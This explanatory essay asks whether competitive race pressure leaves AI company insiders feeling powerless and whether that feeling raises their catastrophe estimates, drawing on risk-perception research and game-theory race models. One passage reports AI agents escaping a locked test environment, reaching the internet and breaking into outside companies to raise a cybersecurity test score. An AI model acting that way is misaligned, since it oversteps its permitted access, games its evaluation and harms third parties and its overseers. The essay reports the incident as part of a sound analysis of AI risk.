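# Race pressure and AI insiders' sense of control over the risk of catastrophe

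## Why would people who build AI feel that they do not control where it leads?

Race pressure is the incentive to move faster, or to take less care, because a rival may get ahead. It affects the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and governments that want their own country's companies to lead. Insiders are the AI companies' leaders and their current and former employees. Many of them think AI could cause human extinction or a disaster of comparable size, and some give a probability for this, called their catastrophe estimate.

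The wording of these estimates varies as much as the numbers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The interviewer had asked for his "p(doom)", roughly the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and chose looser words, so his 25% may include outcomes short of extinction. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

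These numbers are surprising because insiders know the technology better than almost anyone, chose the work, and together decide what gets built. Research on risk perception finds that people who feel in control of a hazard usually judge it less dangerous, so one might expect AI's builders to worry less than other people do.

Some explanations of why people who build AI warn of catastrophe have nothing to do with control. Ghaffary notes in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that critics often dismiss such warnings as marketing, or as a bid for regulation that suits the industry's leaders. Some companies may also attract people who are already worried. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Or the builders may be right about the danger.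 Another explanation is that the race between companies and between states leaves insiders feeling that they control little, and people fear what they do not control.

### Two claims in one explanation

That answer combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that race pressure makes insiders feel they have little control, and the second is that this feeling raises their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

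There is decent evidence that insiders see the race as a constraint. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI progress so that safety work can keep up. According to the statement, every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains that a company that slows down alone may only let its competitors move ahead.

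How much powerlessness this shows is less clear. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in a comment beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". He wrote "willing" rather than "able", and accounts of the race easily confuse "will not" with "cannot". A company that could stop but declines because it would lose too much still has a choice, however unpleasant. The signatures also suggest some sense of control, because people who thought that nothing they did could matter would have had little reason to sign a request.

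The signatories did not address the claim that feeling powerless raises people's estimates of the risk. That claim is about how people form judgements, so a complaint about competition does not settle it, even when the person complaining also gives a high estimate.

### Believing in control and having it

Perceived control is the degree to which a person believes they can change an outcome, whether or not they actually can. Psychologists use the term similarly. For example, *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* defines it as the belief that one can control situations or events to gain rewards and avoid punishments.

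People's sense of control can differ from the control they actually have. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* links this mismatch to the way people assign responsibility for their successes and failures. Control may not help people who do not notice that they have it, a point that *Sense of control buffers against stress* treats as long established. If a company could safely take three more months over a model, but its leaders are convinced that a rival would overtake them, they will behave much as they would if they had no choice. Developers may also overestimate their control by trusting safeguards that do not work.

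In *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, Skinner (1996) sorted more than 100 terms that researchers had used for control and related ideas. Among other distinctions, she separated objective from subjective control, and agents (who acts) from means (by what route) and ends (toward what result). The sentence "insiders feel they have little control" doesn't specify any of this, and the explanation for why they feel that way depends a good deal on these details.

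### Who would be doing the controlling

Personal control is the power that one person holds. An engineer at an AI company can resign, but resigning may not change where AI leads. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" as he left.

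The psychologist Albert Bandura distinguished between two beliefs, and *We Need to Change* applies his distinction to large social transformations. Behavioural self-efficacy is the belief that one can perform an action, and outcome expectancy is the belief that the action will produce the intended result. An engineer may be sure that she can quit, but equally sure that the next model will arrive on the same day without her. Coxon's case only partly fits this pattern. His absence presumably had little effect on anyone's training schedule, but his posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Ghaffary, and members of Congress from both parties called for action in response. An engineer's sense of control may therefore depend on whether she considers the effect of withdrawing her work or of speaking publicly.

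Company control is the power that one company has when it acts alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next flagship model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company moved pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had forced the decision, that the company wanted a higher standard of safety before it trained the next generation, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with progress on security by January. Smaller internal research continued and would make up part of the lost time. The episode is good evidence that a leading company controls its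 own training schedule, but no evidence that it controls the schedules of other companies.

Amodei does claim some influence over rivals, without any agreement between them. Anthropic calls its strategy of getting AI companies to compete on safety the "race to the top". For example, Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, and he is not a neutral judge of his own company's influence. But if he believes his claim, he feels that he has some control over what rivals do.

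Collective control is the power that companies or states have when they act together, for instance by agreeing to limit the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the training delay, Amodei (2026) proposes steps that begin with one company and extend to governments. Anthropic commits on its own to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which he says is legally difficult in parts and needs government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

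Each company may truthfully report that it cannot slow the industry, even though all of them together could. Bandura called the belief that a group can bring about an outcome collective efficacy, and someone can have a great deal of it but very little confidence in their own influence. *The convergence paradox* summarises a link he described between the two, in which people sometimes act through a proxy by getting someone else to secure the result for them. The July statement fits this description. Its signatories could not set limits across the industry themselves, so they asked the US government to help build the means of doing so.

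### What they would be controlling

The word "control" also changes its object from one statement to the next, and three objects matter.

Statements about the race are mostly about the pace of the industry. When insiders say that nobody can slow down alone, they mean that no company or country can slow overall progress by slowing its own work.

"Losing control of AI" usually refers to the behaviour of a company's own AI systems, which is a separate problem from competition between companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They then broke into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher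 who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that September, meant this kind of failure rather than competition when he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", although he named rapid acceleration as what might cause it.

A company can control its models without controlling the pace of AI development, and vice versa. A company with no rivals could still train a model that escapes its supervision, while one whose models behave perfectly could still be unable to slow an industry full of careless competitors. After the July break-ins, OpenAI had failed to control its agents but could still control its training runs, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced it to pause.

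*Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei both suggest that competition can worsen dangers that would exist without it. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* fear that capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and they add separately that competition discourages anyone from slowing that acceleration. Amodei lists losing control of AI systems among the risks, along with misuse and economic disruption, and says that a commercial race to the bottom can make all of them more acute.

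The last thing insiders might control is the final outcome, which is what a catastrophe estimate is about. Controlling the pace of development gives them control over the outcome only if the time gained goes into something that works and nobody outside the arrangement causes a catastrophe. Well-behaved systems do not guarantee a safe outcome either, because people can misuse an obedient system.

### How someone could feel powerless and give a high estimate for other reasons

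A small calculation helps to separate the two claims. Suppose an insider thinks that the industry will take either a careful path or a hasty one. Let *s* be the chance that it takes the careful path, *c* the chance of catastrophe on that path, and *h* the chance of catastrophe on the hasty path. Her estimate *p* is then

*p* = *s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

With invented values of *s* = 20%, *c* = 2% and *h* = 30%, the estimate is about 24%. Her resignation would barely change *s*, so she has almost no personal control. If the companies reached an agreement that held, *s* would rise to 100% and the estimate would fall to 2%, so together they could lower it by about 22 percentage points. It is therefore consistent for her to feel helpless, believe that the industry has great power over the outcome, and estimate the risk at 24%.

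Amodei reasoned along these lines on CNN in September 2026. He said that a single percentage sounds like a roll of the dice, and that he would rather describe a fork in which the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right paths, but on the wrong ones could be higher than the 10% people quote. He urged people to "focus on our agency". As Hindustan Times reported his remarks, he did not estimate how likely the industry is to take the right path, which is the probability a race would presumably change most. He also warned that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge, so slowing down is not necessarily the right path.

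Even if race pressure does make our insider feel that she controls little, that feeling might not affect her estimate, for at least three reasons.

She may think that the danger lies in the technology, so that *c* and *h* are both 24% and the value of *s* makes no difference. If her company had no rivals and all the time it wanted, she would feel much more in control but still say 24%. A colleague who feels just as trapped by the race, but believes that AI is safe on either path, would say close to zero.

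She may instead think that haste itself is dangerous, which makes *h* much larger than *c*. Amodei, for example, writes that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. The race then matters a great deal to her estimate, but as a fact about the world, so an outsider with no stake in any company who accepted the same three numbers would also arrive at 24%. Feeling and fact are hardest to separate with collective control, because believing that the companies cannot agree already means giving *s* a low value, which raises the estimate by arithmetic without any psychological effect.

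Or the influence may run the other way. Someone already convinced that AI will soon outgrow human understanding may conclude that nobody controls where it leads, whether or not there is a race.

The feeling itself would raise her estimate only if it distorted her judgement. For example, two insiders might look at the same evidence about their rivals, and the one who felt helpless might put *s* at 10% and the other at 40%. With the invented figures above, their estimates would be about 27% and 19%. To detect such an effect, a researcher would have to compare people who know the same things but feel different amounts of control.

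## How does a sense of control usually change the risk people see?

Research links a sense of control with lower perceived risk, but the link is weaker and less direct than summaries often suggest. Psychologists have rarely compared people who know the same things about a danger but feel different amounts of control over it. More often, they have asked whether the hazards that seem least controllable also seem riskiest, or whether people who feel in control of a misfortune think it is less likely to happen to them. Almost all of this research concerns dangers that harm people one at a time.

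### What people mean when they call a hazard risky

In psychometric research, people rate hazards on qualities such as dread and familiarity, and researchers compare those ratings with how risky the hazards seem. In an early and influential study published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber report repeating the study in 2013 with 75 Americans and nearly the same instructions.

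Some participants judged the risk of death from each item. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes immediately or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how much a person can control it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

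Ratings on these scales overlap a great deal. In *Rating the Risks*, experts, students, League members and business club members judged the same 30 hazards. The risks that people faced voluntarily were typically also risks they thought controllable and well known. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping ratings with a few underlying ones, reduced the nine scales to two factors that looked the same in all four groups. Researchers usually call these factors dread risk and unknown risk.

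As Fox-Glassman and Weber describe the 1978 results, the dread risk factor combined a gut feeling of dread with potential for catastrophe and near-certain death, while the unknown risk factor covered hazards that were new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood. Later work, including Slovic's widely cited *Perception of risk* (1987), added lack of control to the dread factor. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber found that lack of control and lack of choice contributed more to dread than in 1978, and that dread had more influence on perceived risk.

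Control's place in the dread factor means only that ratings of control move with the other ratings in that factor. In the 2013 data, controllability had a correlation of −0.70 with dread and −0.63 with the potential to kill many people at once (correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship). Any of these qualities could be making hazards look riskier, so the pattern doesn't show that lack of control is the cause.

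Across 30 hazards, the averages that Fox-Glassman and Weber published give a correlation of only about −0.16 between controllability and perceived risk. It falls to almost nothing without nuclear power, which participants considered the least controllable hazard and the second riskiest. The correlation between perceived risk and the deadliness of a mishap is about 0.85. Participants rated handguns the riskiest hazard even though they thought them fairly controllable (4.9 out of 7), and smoking, with a controllability rating of 5.0, tied with firefighting as the third riskiest. *Rating the Risks* similarly found that ratings of dread and deadliness, together with the number of deaths people expected, were enough to predict the risk judgements of students and League members almost perfectly.

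The question about control also covered only people's control over their own survival. Participants judged how far someone exposed to the hazard could "by personal skill or diligence, avoid death or serious injury". Skiing scores high because a skier can stay on easy slopes. The score doesn't reflect whether she could close a dangerous resort or whether governments could make the sport safer. This kind of control is very different from a company's control over its models or an industry's control over its pace.

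### Comparing hazards and comparing people

These correlations compare hazards, usually after researchers have averaged everyone's ratings of each one. A strong correlation would mean, for example, that nuclear power seems both riskier and less controllable than cycling. It wouldn't mean that people who feel especially helpless about nuclear power think it riskier than other people do, but the explanation for insiders' fears depends on that kind of difference between people.

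Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reanalysed the answers of 95 laypeople in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. For each of 30 hazards, they correlated individuals' risk judgements with the same individuals' ratings on nine scales, including control. For 22 hazards, people who thought a mishap more likely to be fatal also thought the hazard riskier, with a correlation of at least 0.20. Dread had a correlation that strong for 13 hazards. Control was one of six scales that had little relation to perceived risk. Only one of those scales' 180 correlations was stronger than 0.30. People who thought exposure to pesticides was involuntary judged pesticides slightly riskier.

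Slovic and colleagues expected low correlations, for reasons that have little to do with psychology. Careless answers and personal habits in using a scale create noise that averaging removes. Agreement among respondents also hides relationships. If everybody says that nuclear power is uncontrollable, control can't explain why they disagree about its risk, and a survey of AI insiders who all felt equally powerless would have the same problem. Gardner and colleagues had earlier avoided this problem by seeking out people likely to disagree about nuclear power, including Sierra Club members, Rotary Club members, car wash attendants and nuclear engineers. Among 367 respondents, they found many of the relationships that appear in comparisons between hazards. The evidence from individuals is therefore mixed, and it supports the theory best where opinions differ most.

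Insiders are also experts, and the experts in *Rating the Risks* judged risk differently from everyone else. Their judgements followed the number of deaths each hazard causes in a year so closely that they seemed to treat the two as the same thing, and were unrelated to any of the nine qualities, including control. Perhaps technical knowledge keeps feelings about control out of an estimate. But the researchers could find technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards, whereas AI has never caused human extinction, so there are no past cases to count. Slovic and colleagues listed as an open question whether experts who must go beyond hard evidence have the same difficulties as laypeople.

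Losing control of a hazard can also reasonably raise concern because people learn something about the hazard from it. Slovic and colleagues asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. Some were familiar misfortunes, such as a bus skidding on ice, while others hinted at a fault in a whole class of machines, such as a badly designed steering system in a new car. The women worried more about accidents that suggested a breakdown in safety controls, and thought those accidents deserved more effort to prevent. The number of deaths affected neither judgement. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had a similar effect on the public, because it suggested that nobody understood reactors well enough to control them. Someone who raised her catastrophe estimate after AI agents escaped from a test would likewise be responding to evidence about the technology, and she could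 do so without feeling any less powerful herself.

### One's own risk and other people's

Research on optimistic bias, the tendency to judge one's own risk lower than that of comparable people, is more relevant to the question because it compares people. Neil Weinstein's 1980 study is a standard reference, and researchers have since found the bias for car accidents, crime, illness, unwanted pregnancy and many other misfortunes. Weinstein also found that the bias shrank among people who had experienced a misfortune and among people he had prompted to think about their own risky behaviour.

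The word "bias" applies to groups, because if most people say they are safer than average, some must be wrong, but any one of them may be right. When researchers could compare estimates with actual risks, people seem to have erred more by exaggerating others' danger than by underrating their own, according to Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?* (2001).

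The bias is larger when people feel in control. Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, combined 27 independent samples and found that the more control people perceived over future events, the more optimistic they were about themselves relative to others. The relationship's strength varied with participants' nationality, whether they were students or at high risk, and how researchers measured the bias. An earlier analysis of 21 studies, which Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd cite, found a correlation of 0.49. They call this a large effect, and it means that perceived control statistically accounts for about a quarter of the variation in optimistic bias.

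However, optimistic bias is the gap between people's estimates of their own risk and of other people's, so a correlation between sense of control and the bias doesn't show which estimate changes. Suppose a driver puts her own chance of an accident at 10% and the average driver's at 20%. If she loses confidence in her driving and raises her own figure to 20%, the bias disappears. It also disappears if she keeps her own figure and lowers the average driver's to 10%, but then she is no more worried than before. Many studies can't distinguish these cases because they only ask people how their risk compares with other people's.

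Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd therefore looked for studies that had asked about the two risks separately, but very few of these reported the results they needed. The table gives the correlations between perceived control and estimated risk in four samples. A negative number means that people who felt more in control gave lower estimates.

| Sample | Misfortune | Own risk | Other people's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
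| 241 heterosexual people at low risk | HIV infection | −0.14 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 147 gay men at high risk | HIV infection | −0.28 | −0.29 |
| 493 heterosexual people at high risk | HIV infection | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| 84 Dutch secondary-school students | Five misfortunes, including cancer and suicide | −0.33 | 0.05 (not significant) |

In every sample, people who felt less in control thought themselves more at risk. Another study of 535 visitors to a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases found the same. The relationship between perceived control and estimates of other people's risk appeared only some of the time and was usually weaker. Even the relationship with people's own risk was modest. A correlation of −0.28 means that perceived control accounts for about 8% of the differences between people's estimates.

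None of this establishes that feeling in control lowers people's estimates of their own risk. When Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd wrote, nobody had published an experiment that changed people's sense of control over a misfortune and then measured this bias. Someone who feels in control of whether she catches HIV may use condoms every time, in which case her low estimate is correct. Mood could also explain some of the link, because sadness and anxiety raise people's estimates of their own risk fairly consistently. An anxious person might report both a high risk and little control over it, and researchers studying control had not checked whether people who felt little control were also more anxious.

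Experience can also change how people estimate their own risk. After an earthquake in California, Burger and Palmer surveyed students at a university near the epicentre. Three days after the quake, students thought they were as likely as anyone else to be badly hurt in a natural disaster. Three months later, a different group of students there again thought they were safer than others. The two groups gave similar estimates for other people. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd consider one possible explanation, that a disaster briefly breaks people's illusion of control, although it also makes injury much easier to imagine.

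### Choosing a hazard and controlling what it does

A person can choose to face a hazard without having any control over the outcome. An airline passenger decides to fly but has no influence on whether the plane lands safely. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants saw commercial flying this way. They rated it toward the voluntary end of one scale (2.9, where 1 is fully voluntary) and near the uncontrollable end of another (2.7, where 1 is uncontrollable).

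Flying is unusual in this respect. Across the 30 hazards, activities that seemed more voluntary also seemed more controllable, with an absolute correlation of 0.80. People choose to ride a bicycle and also steer it, while most have little say over whether there is a nuclear plant nearby or how it runs. It is therefore hard to tell from comparisons between hazards whether choice or control matters more, and a study with a loose question about "control" may be measuring either.

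Control over an outcome and the choice to take part in an activity could affect perceived risk differently. Control should lower it, because someone who can prevent harm has less to fear, and the research on optimistic bias fits that. The effect of choice is harder to predict. People who choose a dangerous activity have a motive to believe it safe, and may have chosen it because they already thought so. But they would also have themselves to blame if it went wrong, and anticipating that regret could make the risk seem greater. If so, an engineer who freely joined an AI company but could do little about where AI led might see more risk than one who had never had the choice.

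Choice seems to affect which risks people will accept, but this is separate from how large they think the risks are. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risks and benefits of common activities. According to Slovic and colleagues, he concluded that the public will accept risks from voluntary activities such as skiing that are about 1,000 times greater than those it tolerates from involuntary hazards with the same benefit. Critics have disputed his assumptions at length. Whether or not he was right, a skier may be fully aware of a large risk and accept it because she enjoys skiing.

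Weber and colleagues have modelled decisions like hers with a simple equation, which Fox-Glassman and Weber set out:

willingness to take the risk = perceived benefit − *b* × perceived risk

Here *b* stands for how much the person minds risk. Suppose *b* is 1 for two engineers considering a job at an AI company. One sees a benefit of 8 and a risk of 6, and the other sees a benefit of 3 and a risk of 1. Benefit minus *b* times risk is 2 for both, so they are equally willing to take the job, though the first thinks it far more dangerous. An insider can therefore choose to work on AI while estimating a high risk of catastrophe, so her decision is poor evidence that she thinks the risk is low.

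A skier who gives up the sport removes the danger to herself, but an AI researcher who resigns is as exposed to an AI catastrophe as she was before. She could choose whether to contribute to the hazard but not whether to be exposed to it. Joining may have given her some of the responsibility and very little control, though people can also feel less responsible when many others share the responsibility.

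### Dangers that threaten everyone

Climate change is a better comparison than cycling or HIV because it threatens whole societies. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg combined 83 studies with more than 70,000 participants in 17 countries. According to the university's *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others*, 65% of participants rated their own risk from climate change below other people's. The gap was largest when people compared themselves with their fellow citizens or with humanity. Only two studies found no gap, both of farmers, in China and South Korea, whom climate change had already affected directly.

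The Gothenburg results show that people can take a global danger seriously and still see it as mainly a threat to other people, so a question about "the risk" of a disaster can get different answers depending on whose risk people have in mind. The results are not about control, and the researchers could not say whether participants were wrong, because the studies had not measured anyone's actual risk. Many participants may have been right, since the gap was also wider in countries that face less climate risk.

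A survey from the COVID-19 pandemic comes closest to testing whether a sense of control affects the danger people see for society as a whole. Researchers questioned 1,145 people in late March 2020, as American states were issuing stay-at-home orders, and surveyed 683 of them again a month later. Participants rated how likely they were to catch the virus compared with others of their age and sex, and whether it posed a real danger to the health of the human population. They also answered general questions about whether they felt able to achieve their goals and how much obstacles beyond their control got in the way.

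People with a strong sense of control saw less danger for themselves and for humanity. After the researchers adjusted for age, income, politics and other differences, the odds of rating the danger to humanity as high were about 42% lower for people with a strong sense of control than for people with a weak one. Because about nine in ten participants rated the danger as high, this is a difference of only about five percentage points. Politics mattered more, with odds about three-quarters lower for Republicans than for Democrats.

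In April the researchers changed the question about the public to how likely "a person" was to catch the virus. People with a strong sense of control again gave lower answers. They also still rated themselves safer than their peers, but when they judged their own chance of infection without comparing themselves to anyone, the link with control was too weak to be statistically reliable. This is almost the reverse of the older HIV studies, where control affected people's estimates of their own risk more consistently than their estimates of other people's. As one possible explanation, the researchers had suggested that people who feel in control of their own lives may believe that outcomes are controllable in general, and so expect society to protect itself. Such people would give a higher value to *s*, the chance that the careful path wins in the fork described in the previous section.

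This survey is the best evidence that a personal sense of control can affect how people judge a danger to everyone. However, it was correlational, and its questionnaire asked about control over life in general, not whether participants thought that they or anyone else could control the pandemic. Some of the relationship may reflect temperament, since confident people may expect most things to go well. An AI executive could score very high on such a questionnaire and still believe that no company can slow the race.

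### How far the findings carry over to a global disaster

The most consistent finding is that people who feel in control think they are safer than others. That comparison doesn't apply to human extinction, which would kill insiders along with everyone else. The pattern is more likely to affect estimates whose wording includes smaller catastrophes, because people can imagine escaping those, perhaps by being rich or living far from the likely targets.

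Feeling in control lowers people's estimates of their own risk mainly because they expect to take precautions, such as driving carefully or using a condom. An estimate of extinction is also an estimate of one's own death, which could be a reason to apply the finding to it, but no private precaution works against extinction. The comparison with personal risks makes most sense for the few people whose decisions could affect the outcome for everyone, such as the head of a leading AI company. It makes much less sense for most employees, unless they think of control as something their company or the industry has.

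The answers in these studies also take a different form from a catastrophe estimate. Participants in the psychometric studies ranked hazards against one another, and the COVID-19 survey divided a scale at its midpoint. A catastrophe estimate is a probability for something that has never happened, and any feedback on it will come too late to be useful. A change in how worried people feel might change that probability a lot or not at all, and the correlations above can't be used to convert one into the other.

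The comparison between one's own risk and other people's is the part of this research that applies best to AI leaders. A leader who trusts her own company's safeguards resembles a driver who trusts her own skill, so the research suggests she would think a disaster more likely at a rival's laboratory than at hers. Her estimate of the risk to the world would then depend on how dangerous she thinks the rivals are and how many of them she expects to stay in the race. She could be optimistic about her own company and still give a high estimate for the industry.

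## How can competition leave everyone in a race with little control?

A leader who trusts her own company more than its rivals still has to decide whether to slow down, and the result depends partly on what the rivals do. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions like this. Even in its simplest models, with two players and two choices, companies that would all rather slow down together than all race can end up racing, either because each doubts that the others would slow down or because each wants to race even if the others did.

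### Two labs that can slow down or race

Suppose two AI labs each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will choose. The invented payoffs in the table represent how good each outcome is for a lab, counting everything it cares about, including profit and the risk of catastrophe.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

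Both labs do best when both slow down. A lab that slows down alone does worst, because it loses its position while the rival's work stays just as dangerous. The right choice therefore depends on how likely the rival is to slow down. If that probability is *q*, the lab can expect:

slowing down: 4*q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = 4*q*

racing: 3*q* + 2 × (1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

Slowing down has the higher expected payoff only when 4*q* is greater than 2 + *q*, so *q* must be greater than two-thirds. A lab that thinks its rival is 70% likely to slow down should slow down too (2.8 for slowing down against 2.7 for racing), but if it thinks the chance is only 60%, it should race (2.4 against 2.6).

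Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each side prefers joint restraint but will hold back only if it is confident that the other will too. If two labs are each 60% sure that the other will hold back, and that is not confident enough, both will race even though both wanted to slow down. Each will then see the other racing and conclude that its doubts were justified.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would dominate the market for years, racing is worth 5*q* + 2 × (1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*. Slowing down then beats racing only if *q* is greater than 2, but a probability can't exceed 1, so no level of trust is enough. Even a lab that is certain its rival will slow down gets 5 by racing and only 4 by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up with 2 when they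 could have had 4.

Axios called the situation of today's labs "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but a lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both games. Which one the labs are in depends on what a lab would do if it were sure that its rivals would slow down. If it would slow down too, reliable inspections might be all the labs need. If it would race, inspections would only show it that it could get ahead, and the labs would need something that changes the payoffs, such as a law with heavy penalties.

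### What makes cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list five changes that make companies more willing to cooperate: more trust that the other side will cooperate, a better result when both cooperate, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a rival's cooperation, and a worse result when nobody cooperates.

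In the assurance game above, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in favor of slowing down lowers the confidence a lab needs in its rival from two-thirds to one-half. For example, if slowing down alone had a payoff of 1 instead of 0, perhaps because customers rewarded the more careful lab, slowing down would be as good as racing when the rival had an even chance of slowing down too.

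The prisoner's dilemma is harder to escape. More trust doesn't help, and neither does a one-point improvement in the payoff for slowing down alone. The lab has to come to prefer joint restraint to racing alone, so either the payoff for joint restraint must rise or the payoff for racing alone must fall. Askell and colleagues think that liability law, regulation and customers change the payoffs in this way in older industries such as pharmaceuticals, where companies also want to be first but rarely compete by abandoning safety. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm would fall on other people, and a company can't fully compensate for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

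Repeating the choice can help even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the labs choose again every few months, and each slows down until the other races, then races for good. A lab that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, while one that keeps slowing down gets 4 each time. With these payoffs, slowing down is worthwhile if there is at least a one-in-three chance of another round after each one. But this works only if each lab can detect cheating while it still has time to respond. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played only once.

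Repetition can also make a dangerous race look harmless for a while. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player earns more in every round by developing unsafely, and two unsafe players earn more per round than two safe ones. But unsafe development carries a risk of losing everything, which builds up as the race goes on. Over the whole race, two players who always develop safely expect 59 points each. Two who always develop unsafely expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss, so they do worse on average once the risk passes about 13%. As the title indicates, players who fell behind were especially likely to develop unsafely.

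### Measuring control

Payoffs can explain why a lab might race, but not how much control it has over the risk. One way to measure an actor's control is by how much it could change the risk by choosing differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if two labs race, 18% if one slows down and 8% if both do. One lab's control is then 2 percentage points, and the two labs' collective control is 12.

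A lab's control depends on what its rival has already done. The first lab to slow down can lower the risk by only 2 points, to 18%, while the second can then lower it by another 10, to 8%. If the first lab knew that its example would persuade the second to follow, it would have control over all 12 points. Amodei believes something like this happens when rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices.

The measure doesn't cover a lab's willingness to slow down or how much control its leaders feel they have. Their sense of control depends on what they believe these three risks are.

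*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), models a race similar to the invented example above. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, and a catastrophe that starts at any lab destroys the value of all three. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses top human experts in every field.

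In this model, when all three labs race, each devotes half its computing power to capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts that share almost to zero, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. A common rule that holds all three labs to the same very low share lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the probability to 6%. Company control is therefore 18 percentage points, and collective control is 69.

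Gan gives two reasons why the labs in his model race so hard. Each lab considers the danger to itself but not the danger its speed creates for the others, and each hopes to win a commercial prize that would otherwise go to the others. As a result, a month's delay must reduce the danger 33 times as much for a racing lab to accept it as for the three labs to accept it when deciding together. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders of removing the causes. If the risk from racing is 25%, that share is 44%.

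Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore can't show that real companies would race this hard. It is more useful for comparing restraint by one lab with restraint by all, and for showing what happens when a rule covers safety but not speed. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would also spend more on capability research, and the risk would fall only to about 54%.

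### How a race wears down safety

In Gan's model, labs hold their safety spending fixed and choose how fast to go. The earlier *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and choose how careful to be. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

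Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The reasoning is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *t*, its chance of winning rises by *t*/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it has made disaster more likely by *t*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss balance:

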